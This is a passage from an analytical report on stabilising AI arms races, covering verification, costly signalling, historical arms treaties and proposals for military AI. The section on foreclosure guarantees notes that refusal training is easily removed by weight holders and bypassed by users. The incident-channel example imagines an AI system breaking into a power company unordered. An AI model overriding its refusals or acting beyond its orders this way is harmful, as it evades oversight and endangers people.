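| Responding takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

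Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable to both countries, so they will give up more to keep it. The last row is discouraging for close rivals, since a country with equal computing power that is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between these rivals possible at the start.

Gan stresses that these dates are not forecasts. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and many of the other inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The qualitative result is more robust, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. If the agreement also froze the number and quality of chips, the time needed to catch up would stay at 12 months. A limit on chips may therefore matter as much as a limit on research for a five-year pause like the one in Plan A.

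The model is optimistic in two ways. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would raise the cost of monitoring at the start to about 5.2, far more than either country would pay. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets it might reveal. If faster inspections reveal more, Coe and Vaynman's upper limit could end the agreement before the cost of monitoring does.

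The danger of the technology also makes the threat that deters cheating less believable. In this model, the threat is to resume racing, and a country will not do that if a race would probably destroy it. With the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. The agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

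### When knowing more adds to the danger

Better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous for everyone, not only for the state that gives it away. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI system, each choosing how careful to be. Care reduces the chance of disaster but slows the team down. In their model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

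A simple version shows why. Suppose Norland's and Estia's capabilities are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, and the one with the higher capability minus care wins. A winner with a care level of 0.5 has a 50% chance of disaster. Each government thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If neither government knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a care level of 0.5. Being less careful would improve a government's chance of winning, but not by enough to justify the extra danger.

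If both know everything, the leader sets its level of care equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it would lose to a rival that took no care if it chose a higher level, so it chooses 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. Knowledge lowers the risk only if the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

The size of this effect depends on how much a lead determines who wins. Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as Gan describes it, examines how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. If luck can raise or lower the leader's margin by up to 0.8 in the example, the risk of disaster is about 17% when neither side knows the capabilities and 18% when both do. A government gains less by cutting corners if bad luck may still make it lose, so knowing that its rival is close behind changes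 little.

In these examples the two sides are already racing. Under an agreement that holds, neither has to cut corners to stay ahead, and inspection helps the agreement hold. The danger is that inspectors will reveal that the countries are nearly level shortly before the agreement breaks down. Having inspectors report only whether each country is within the limits would reduce this danger and protect more secrets.

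But Norland still needs some information about Estia's progress. The time Norland has to respond to a secret project depends on how far behind Estia is, so without knowing that, it cannot know how quickly its inspectors must find such a project.

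## How can a state show that it does not intend to attack?

Inspectors can tell Norland how far Estia's research has got, but not what Estia would do with a lead. If Estia is a security seeker, it has to prove that in some other way. A promise is not enough, because a hostile Estia would make the same promise.

### What makes a signal convincing

A signal works if a security-seeking state would be willing to send it and an expansionist state would not. Suppose Estia offers to close its only factory for long-range drones, and Norland will restrain itself if it finds the offer convincing. A security-seeking Estia would then gain 4, because its payoff is 5 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual arming. An expansionist Estia would also gain 4, because it would use Norland's trust to arm alone and get 5 instead of 1.

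Closing the factory costs a security seeker 1 in lost jobs and sales. It costs an expansionist 5, because it would have to rebuild the factory in secret before it could attack. Estia could also spend 3 on a gesture with no military effect, such as a peace monument.

| | Gain from being trusted | Cost of closing the factory | Cost of the monument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking Estia** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
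| **Expansionist Estia** | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Closing the factory would show that Estia is a security seeker, because no other kind of state would do it. Building the monument would cost a security seeker three times as much but would not show this, since either kind of Estia would build it.

Real signals rarely separate the two kinds of state this cleanly, but they can still be useful. Suppose Norland thinks there is a 40% chance that Estia is expansionist, and that 90% of security seekers would close the factory but only 20% of expansionists would. If Estia closes it, Norland should lower its estimate to 13%. If Estia keeps it open, Norland should raise its estimate to 84%, so a security seeker that does not send an expected signal will look hostile.

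Some signals are credible because they are risky to send. Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. The gesture has to be large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making it, but not so large that a trustworthy state is afraid to make it.

A state can show that it does not intend to attack by holding back in the first stage of a decision that is split into stages. Suppose Norland and Estia decide on 70% of their drones first, see what the other has done, and then decide on the rest. Each stage carries its share of the usual payoffs, from Matrix A for an expansionist and from Matrix B with S = −5 for a security seeker. An expansionist that held back in the first stage to win trust, and then armed in the second, would get at most 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. It would get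 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 by arming immediately against a trusting rival, so it would not hold back.

First-stage restraint is therefore convincing. It is also less risky than deciding on all the drones at once, because a state whose rival turns out to be hostile can still arm in the second stage. A security seeker needs 62% trust to take the first step and 75% to make the whole decision at once. If the first stage covered only 10% of the drones, an expansionist would get 4.8 by pretending and 1.4 by arming immediately, so restraint would not distinguish it from a security seeker.

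In a 2005 book, Kydd argued that rational states can use costly gestures to reduce even very high distrust to a manageable level. In a laboratory test by Yoder and Haynes, however, reassurance helped less than predicted, which is a reason to expect less from such gestures in practice.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can *sink costs* by paying immediately for an action such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by creating an *audience cost*, which they will suffer only if they break their word. An example of an audience cost is the anger of voters who heard a public promise.

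In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguishes costly signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later, which gives four types. The examples here are ways for Estia to signal peace.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | *Sunk cost*: destroying its landing craft | *Reducible cost*: leaving a deposit abroad that it gets back if it keeps its word |
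| **Pays later** | *Installment cost*: funding a peacekeeping force on its border every year | *Tied hands*: a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Installment costs are less certain because a government may stop paying them.

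Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives and money if there is a war. Building shelters therefore makes a state's threat to fight more believable. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. Shortly before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties.

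A state can signal that it does not intend to attack by leaving its own people exposed to retaliation. The American air force general Carl Spaatz thought that whether the Soviet Union was building civilian shelters could be one of the most significant indicators of its intentions. But this indicator is ambiguous, since a state that wanted only security would also want shelters if it feared an attack.

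### Do people believe costly signals?

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

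| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made signals more convincing at both the low and high levels. For the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. A low-cost signal may suggest that the sender is unwilling to bear a higher cost. High installment costs did not differ significantly from no cost, perhaps because people discount future costs.

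Comparisons between rows are less reliable. The average ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45 even though none of those scenarios involved a cost, so the wording of the scenarios must have affected the ratings a good deal. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments.

Participants rated even free threats as fairly credible. However, Quek's earlier experiments, in which players earned money according to their choices, suggest that credibility ratings may not predict behaviour. Players with more at stake were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but opponents were equally likely to back down whether or not a player had sunk costs.

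Politicians seem to respond to signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli Knesset and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how the members judged a leader's resolve.

All these experiments tested threats. The evidence is thinner for assurances, which have to convince people that a state will not fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2021 article by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes assurances more credible, and a survey experiment on East Asia by Takei (2025), which concluded that audience costs can do the same. Such a reputation is of little use to a government that has not yet built one, and a state that wants reassurance often has good reason to distrust its rival.

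### The Soviet cuts of 1988

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, roughly a tenth, within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union.

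Gorbachev's choice of which forces to withdraw mattered as much as the number. He promised to withdraw tank divisions and assault-crossing units. An army planning to invade Western Europe would need tank divisions close to the border and equipment for crossing rivers and its rivals' defences. A government that only wanted to save money could have cut forces deep inside its own territory instead.

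Western governments disagreed about what the cuts meant. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, had been urging the West since 1987 to take Gorbachev at his word. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming American national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush ordered a policy review that took months, but by the end of May he was proposing equal limits on American and Soviet troops in Europe.

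Scowcroft's caution was reasonable. The speech was at first only a promise, which made it harder for Gorbachev to back out but did not yet remove any tanks. Even after the cuts, the Soviet Union and its allies would have more tanks in Europe than NATO. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on Cold War signals that succeeded or failed, Bowen (2021) also stresses how much conflicting information policymakers have to sort through.

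Scholars still disagree about why reassurance worked. Kydd applies his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev's gestures, which also included the withdrawal from Afghanistan. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) presents the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust. Others emphasise the weakness of the Soviet economy, which made a huge army hard to afford.

The economic explanation weakens the signal, because an expansionist government that was short of money might have made cuts too. Suppose a sceptical Western official thought there was a 60% chance that the Soviet Union was still expansionist, a 40% chance that an expansionist government would make these cuts, and an 80% chance that a peaceful one would. The cuts should lower the official's 60% estimate only to 43%. In 1989 the Soviet Union let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending troops. If there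 was a 5% chance that an expansionist government would have done that and a 60% chance that a peaceful one would have, the estimate should fall from 43% to 6%.

On these numbers, the cuts alone would not have justified trusting Moscow, but they made the later evidence easier to believe. Sending a costly signal can itself require trust. Gorbachev had to trust the West somewhat before he could risk weakening his own forces, just as a security seeker in the two-stage example needs 62% trust to take the first step.

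### When one state may win outright

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States is likely to develop powerful AI well before anyone else. Its rivals might fear that this would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely, and they might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using such an advantage to threaten rivals' survival. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not do this.

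The model has three steps. The leading state sends a signal, its rival decides whether to start a preventive war, and if there is no war, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose Norland is the leader and each side would lose 3 in a war. An aggressive Norland would gain 10 from dominating Estia, and a restrained Norland would gain nothing. Estia would lose 20 if dominated.

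Sunk costs cannot reassure Estia here. A restrained Norland would pay up to 3 to avoid a war, but an aggressive Norland would pay up to 13, because it would also get to dominate Estia. An aggressive Norland would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since Norland pays them whether or not it attacks.

A penalty that Norland suffers only if it attacks Estia can reassure Estia. If the penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive Norland does better by leaving Estia alone. A restrained Norland loses nothing by agreeing to the penalty, so both kinds agree to it. Estia never finds out which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because neither kind has a reason to attack.

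It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think some audience cost would remain, since a country might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this cost would be large enough.

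The **power-shift problem** is that a signal has to bind Norland as it will be after its power grows, not as it is today. Suppose Norland leaves a deposit abroad worth 5% of its annual output. If AI then makes its economy ten times as large, the deposit is worth only 0.5% of output, and Norland might give it up with little regret.

One possible deposit is computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay there indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would have to be returned at some date, and the United States would then be free to attack. But the deposit would have to be very large, and an aggressive state might take it back by force while attacking its rival.

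A penalty could also be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a mechanism that shuts off power to military data centres if it detects an American first strike. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would needlessly cut power to the data centres, and a rival might try to cause one.

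### When intentions change

The other obstacle Patell and Guest identify is the **type-shift problem**. A government may be sincere when it promises restraint, but its successor may not share its intentions, and power could change the ambitions of the people who made the promise.

In the model, Estia refrains from war only if the chance that a restrained Norland turns aggressive is no more than what Estia would lose from war divided by what it would lose from being trampled. In the example, this threshold is 3/20, or 15%. If Norland has a 3% chance each year of turning aggressive, the total risk is 14% after five years and 17% after six, so Estia would tolerate waiting five years for powerful AI, but not six.

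This limit applies only if the penalty would not deter Norland's new leaders. If the penalty exceeded anything they could gain, a change of leadership would not matter. Type shift is therefore most dangerous when a commitment depends on the character of the current government.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures that could be combined, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint. Congress could also get more say over the use of force and more information about secret weapons programmes. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours, so a similar rule might not cover it.

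These measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, Estia's real-world counterparts might conclude that such weapons would soon exist.

### Why uncertainty can make reassurance easier

The case for restraint is stronger if a rival is unsure that the danger is real. Estia will fear being overpowered only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that Norland will get one, and that Norland would use it.

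If Estia is certain of the first two, Norland has to bring the chance of the third below 15% to prevent a war. Suppose instead that Estia thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that Norland would then get it. The danger is within Estia's limit as long as it thinks Norland is no more than 50% likely to use the advantage. Modest evidence of good intentions could therefore be enough, whereas Norland would need near proof in the first case.

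A promise can also be temporary. If Estia expects to catch up within a few years, Norland's promise only has to hold until then.

Sarah Kreps, in a collection written with colleagues, sees uncertainty as the main danger of the years before AGI. She adds that governments find it harder to signal their intentions because companies do much of the work on AI and may have different plans from their governments.

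Uncertainty can calm or frighten Estia, depending on what it would believe if it knew the facts. If a decisive advantage is possible and Norland is about to get one, uncertainty makes Estia less likely to attack. If such an advantage is impossible, as Fearon argues, uncertainty can only add to Estia's fear. A government that believes Fearon should therefore want its rivals to know as much as possible about what AI can do, while one that expects to win outright has a reason to keep them uncertain.

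Kreps wants governments to share enough information for others to track their progress, including test results, the computing power they use and the energy consumption of data centres. She admits that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that is open while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. She proposes proceeding in small, verifiable steps.

Kreps also hopes that AGI itself could reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and could agree on common assumptions for these simulations while keeping their own systems. This might help two security seekers recognise a spiral before it started. But it would be risky for a state to rely on a simulation that its rival had helped to design, and Kreps acknowledges that AGI could reinforce mistaken assumptions if leaders treated its results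 as neutral truth. Her measures also reveal more about a state's capabilities than about its aims.

### Confidence-building measures

States have long used hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and other modest steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. These *confidence-building measures* are easier to agree on than arms limits because they don't require states to give up any weapons.

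Governments have begun to make public promises about military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which asks states to test their systems carefully and keep humans accountable for them. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment includes inspections or penalties, so both depend on the audience cost of breaking a public promise.

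In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Joining such a channel is a weak signal of peaceful aims, because even an expansionist state wants to avoid a war it did not choose. The channel's main use is to explain events that would otherwise look like attacks.

Suppose an Estian AI system breaks into a Norlandic power company during a test. Norland had put the chance that Estia was expansionist at 10%. It thinks an expansionist Estia would be four times as likely as a peaceful one to produce such a break-in, so it raises its estimate to 31%. Estia then uses the channel to hand over the system's records, which show that nobody ordered the attack. If a peaceful Estia would be four times as likely as an expansionist one to have records this convincing, Norland's estimate returns to 10%.

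Unlike a bare denial, the records are hard to fake, and a state that hands them over risks revealing how the system works. An incident channel's value therefore depends heavily on what governments are willing to send through it.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Kreps, lists both openness and technology sharing as ways to make peace more attractive than attacking a rival's AI projects. The two can support each other. A rival that benefits from Norland's progress has more to lose from a war, and regular contact gives it more chances to notice if Norland's intentions change.

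## What do limits on the weapons themselves achieve?

Estia has to worry about a change in Norland's intentions only if Norland has the means to attack. Structural limits aim to take those means away.

Suppose Norland and Estia agree to limit drones to a range of 30 kilometres. If only one state then builds drones, it can guard its border but cannot strike the other's cities, so T falls. The state without drones is in less danger, so S rises.

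| | T | R | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix A** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| T falls | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| T falls and S rises a little | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| T falls and S rises a lot | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | None |
| **Matrix B with S = −5** | 3 | 5 | 1 | −5 | 75% |
| T falls | 2 | 5 | 1 | −5 | 67% |
| T falls and S rises a little | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 40% |
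| T falls and S rises a lot | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | None |

In Matrix A, the fall in T matters most. Once Estia gets less from arming alone than from mutual restraint, it has no reason to hide a drone factory from a neighbour that is holding back. In Matrix B, the rise in S matters most, because Norland needs so much trust only because it fears being unarmed when Estia arms. If S also rises above P, Norland does better by holding back whether or not Estia arms, so it no longer needs to know what Estia wants.

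The limit can also raise P, because two states with short-range drones threaten each other less. If P rises from 1 to 2 in the third row of the table, the trust needed goes up from 33% to 60%. Arming becomes more likely, but each state loses only 1 from it instead of 2.

These benefits disappear if Estia secretly builds long-range drones, so Norland still has to check. But an invasion takes many kinds of equipment, and a limit can cover several of them. Suppose an invader also needs transport aircraft, mobile bridges and fuel depots near the border, and inspectors have a 25% chance of finding each hidden stock. If the chances are independent, the inspectors have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the four stocks.

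### Ceilings on tanks and artillery

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Lower ceilings for particular zones made it harder to mass forces for a surprise attack.

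The negotiators defined a battle tank by features an inspector could measure, so they did not have to argue over whether it was offensive. A vehicle counted if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. Governments exchanged lists of their equipment and its locations every year, and inspectors visited the declared sites at short notice. Inspectors could also ask to search elsewhere, but the host could refuse.

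The members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. But before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of pieces east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. In 1995 Russia, which was fighting in Chechnya, exceeded its limits in the south, and the other members agreed to loosen them. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs.

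The treaty's role in preventing war between the alliances is hard to judge, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect. The treaty did little for small states outside NATO. When the former Soviet republics divided the Soviet quota, Russia's share was about 6,400 tanks and Georgia's was 220. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. A ceiling that balances two alliances can leave S very low for a country that belongs to neither.

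### Aircraft that look different

SALT II, the long-range arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited bombers as well as missiles. Some tankers and submarine hunters had the same basic airframe as bombers. The treaty exempted such aircraft if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features, such as a lack of bomb-bay doors, that showed they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

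Satellites could check this, so neither side had to let inspectors see its other secrets. The United States later added rounded fairings where the wings met the body on B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

Limits that relied on a weapon's outward features failed when the disputed ability was not visible. American officials suspected that a Soviet bomber they called the Backfire could reach the United States, but they could not determine its range from the outside. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, instead gave a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber that ability or increase its production.

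The Senate never approved SALT II. Both governments broadly kept to its numerical limits until 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them after accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The rule about aircraft was therefore never fully tested as a binding obligation.

### Armies that could not invade

Some European researchers of the 1970s and 1980s wanted to redesign whole armies to defend their own country but be unable to invade another. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering the country with small infantry teams, each armed with anti-tank missiles and responsible for a few square kilometres that it knew well. Other designs kept some tanks but made them depend on supplies stored at home, so they could not advance far.

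A state can do this without an agreement. If Norland adopts such a defence, its S rises because it is harder to conquer, and its T falls because it cannot exploit an unarmed Estia. Estia can check by looking for the tank divisions, mobile bridges and supply columns that an invasion would need.

The idea had political influence. West Germany's Social Democrats adopted it, and in 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared that its doctrine was defensive. In 1988 Gorbachev promised to withdraw tank divisions and assault-crossing units, the kind of forces these researchers wanted to remove. But neither alliance rebuilt its armies on such a plan, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would have worked.

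Critics objected that an army that cannot advance cannot recover lost land or rescue an ally, and that an attacker has less to fear if it risks none of its own territory. The war in Ukraine supports the first objection, since Ukraine needed tanks to try to retake land from Russia. It also shows that defensive weapons can help an aggressor. In 2023, Russian minefields and trenches stopped much of Ukraine's counteroffensive and protected Russia's conquests.

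### Why limit a defensive weapon?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is hard to reconcile with this approach because it restricted defences. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to protect no more than two sites against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. They also gave up nationwide defences and any based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

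Suppose Norland and Estia each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and Norland builds a shield that can stop 95. If Estia fires all its warheads first, 905 get through and the shield hardly matters. If Norland attacks first and destroys 900 of Estia's warheads, the shield stops all but 5 of the remaining 100. The shield is therefore much more useful to an attacker than to a victim. It raises Norland's T and lowers Estia's S, even if Norland built it out of fear.

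Both sides used satellites to check compliance with the treaty. A missile shield needs large radars, and satellites could see these years before they were ready. In 1983 the United States detected one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its location broke the treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

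The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had mixed results. Neither side built a nationwide shield while it lasted, but both added many warheads in the 1970s and 1980s by putting several on each missile. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. It still agreed with Russia on further nuclear cuts in 2002 and 2010, but in 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

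Limits should therefore target whatever raises T or lowers S, even if it looks defensive. That could include protection for data centres. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure China. He points out that a state cannot maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures a rival, and that the American industry would be hard to make vulnerable because it is large, has many backups and is mostly privately owned.

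### Removing the ability from AI systems

Patell and Guest propose *foreclosure guarantees*, actions the United States could take now to make it difficult or impossible for itself to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival later. An effective guarantee would bind the country however powerful it became and whoever governed it, so it would avoid both the power-shift and type-shift problems.

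One possible guarantee is that American AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. These abilities may emerge as systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to remove or suppress them. Another possible guarantee is that the systems would refuse to help with an attack even if the American government ordered it.

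Patell and Guest identify four difficulties. The first is steering the systems' behaviour. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often find ways around built-in refusals.

Verification is also hard. Estia would have to confirm that the Norlandic systems it knew about complied, that Norland had no secret ones, and that Norland had not altered a system after the check. Anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

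The third difficulty is dual-use inventions. A system that refuses to design weapons might still invent a manufacturing process that people could use to make them. Blocking all such research would sacrifice much of the benefit of powerful AI.

Finally, AI systems help to build their successors, so each would have to pass the guarantee on. If each new generation had a 95% chance of preserving it, its chance of surviving ten generations would be only about 60%. A method that made the guarantee permanent might also stop people from correcting a system's faults, or let someone lock in harmful principles.

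A more modest option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a signal even if people could easily get around it. The signal would be weak, because an expansionist government could add the same sentence while giving up almost nothing. It would be stronger if removing the sentence required a slow and public process. Another option is to build limits into the chips that run AI, but the technology may take several years to develop.

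### A cartel to keep weapons recognisable

In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the arms control dead zone and think it is hopeless to limit AI itself. They propose that an *AI cartel* of leading states and companies agree to make military systems look different from civilian ones. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and record their reasoning in a form people could audit.

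Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology. The group kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008, when it granted India an exemption.

Rivals might agree because recognisable weapons can deter an enemy openly and leave room for later limits. Companies might agree for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost it up to $600 million a year. AI companies also want to sell to governments, which can set conditions on those sales.

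SALT II suggests which of the proposed markers would help. An aircraft without bomb-bay doors cannot easily drop bombs, so a cheat that copied this feature would lose the ability it wanted. The fairing on the B-52s was closer to a label. A watermark is also a label. Finding one would show that a system was military, but a cheat could leave it off, so its absence would not show that a system was civilian. Special hardware is a better marker if military systems cannot work without it. Otherwise inspectors would have to audit civilian systems too, and the audits could reveal the secrets the cartel was meant to protect.

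Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating or by reaching AGI first, and if its rules did not expose sensitive company information. The plan therefore suits competition over drones and targeting better than a race for superintelligence, in which the first state to finish might win outright.

A cartel might also struggle to enforce its rules on outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe argue that no single country can control AI, citing DeepSeek's progress despite American limits on chip exports to China. DeepSeek's progress is a good reason to include China in the cartel, but it also suggests that other countries could build what the cartel refused to sell them.

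### Competing to build better defences

The engineer Eric Drexler wants to redirect the arms race instead of stopping it. In *Coercive Cooperation* he argues that advanced AI could design and produce defensive weapons on an enormous scale, and develop ways for rivals to verify that the weapons were unsuitable for attack. Inspections would reveal only agreed facts about a weapon, an approach he calls *structured transparency*. Defence companies and armies would have plenty of work, so they might be less inclined to resist.

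Drexler gives mutual cooperation a value of 95 to each side. If one state dominates the other, it gets 100 and the dominated state gets −100. If both seek domination, the result could be anywhere in that range. He writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate.

The numbers do not quite support this, because domination is worth 100 and cooperation 95. If mutual competition, whose outcome is uncertain, is worth 0 on average, Drexler's game is a prisoner's dilemma, though the temptation to seek domination is small. If a state that sought domination ended up in mutual competition whenever its rival noticed in time, a 5% chance of being noticed in time would deter it. Drexler admits that his figures count only material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy. If victory were worth 200, the required chance would rise to about 53%.

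The defences are needed to reduce how much trust a state must have in its rival. Suppose verification lowers the value of seeking domination from 100 to 90, which makes the game an assurance game. A state would still need 95% trust, because being dominated would be so bad. If strong defences raised the loser's payoff from −100 to −5, 50% trust would be enough.

Drexler expects resistance from governments that do not realise such defences are possible, from military institutions built around winning, and from fear that a rival would exploit any move towards cooperation. He suggests that a state which sees the opportunity should put pressure on one that does not, preferably by warning of the dangers of the race instead of threatening punishment. He also thinks a state that understands the offer and still refuses may be hostile. But a peaceful Estia might refuse because it doubted that the defences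 would work. If 80% of expansionist states and 60% of security seekers would refuse, a refusal should raise Norland's estimate of the probability that Estia is expansionist only from 10% to 13%.

The largest problem is timing. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler predicts that secure software will come first, followed by structured transparency, then a huge expansion of manufacturing, and finally large numbers of verifiable defences. He accepts that states may build offensive weapons first and switch to defensive ones later. The new factories could presumably make offensive weapons too, so the most dangerous period might come before the defences are ready.

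The calculation about missile shields also applies here. If Norland's defences were ready a year before Estia's, Norland could attack with less fear of retaliation during that year. The two states would have to build at roughly the same pace, and each would need to see that the other was doing so. Drexler's claim that well-positioned advanced AI can "thwart anything" assumes that the defences will work but does not show how.

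### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report setting out possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the report describes what counts as such a weapon and requires human judgement and control (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). It leaves open whether an agreement would be binding. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Turkey said, in a statement also transcribed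 by the UN, that the references to human control created no new legal standard.

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also points to American opposition. ThePrint reports that both countries argue existing law is sufficient.

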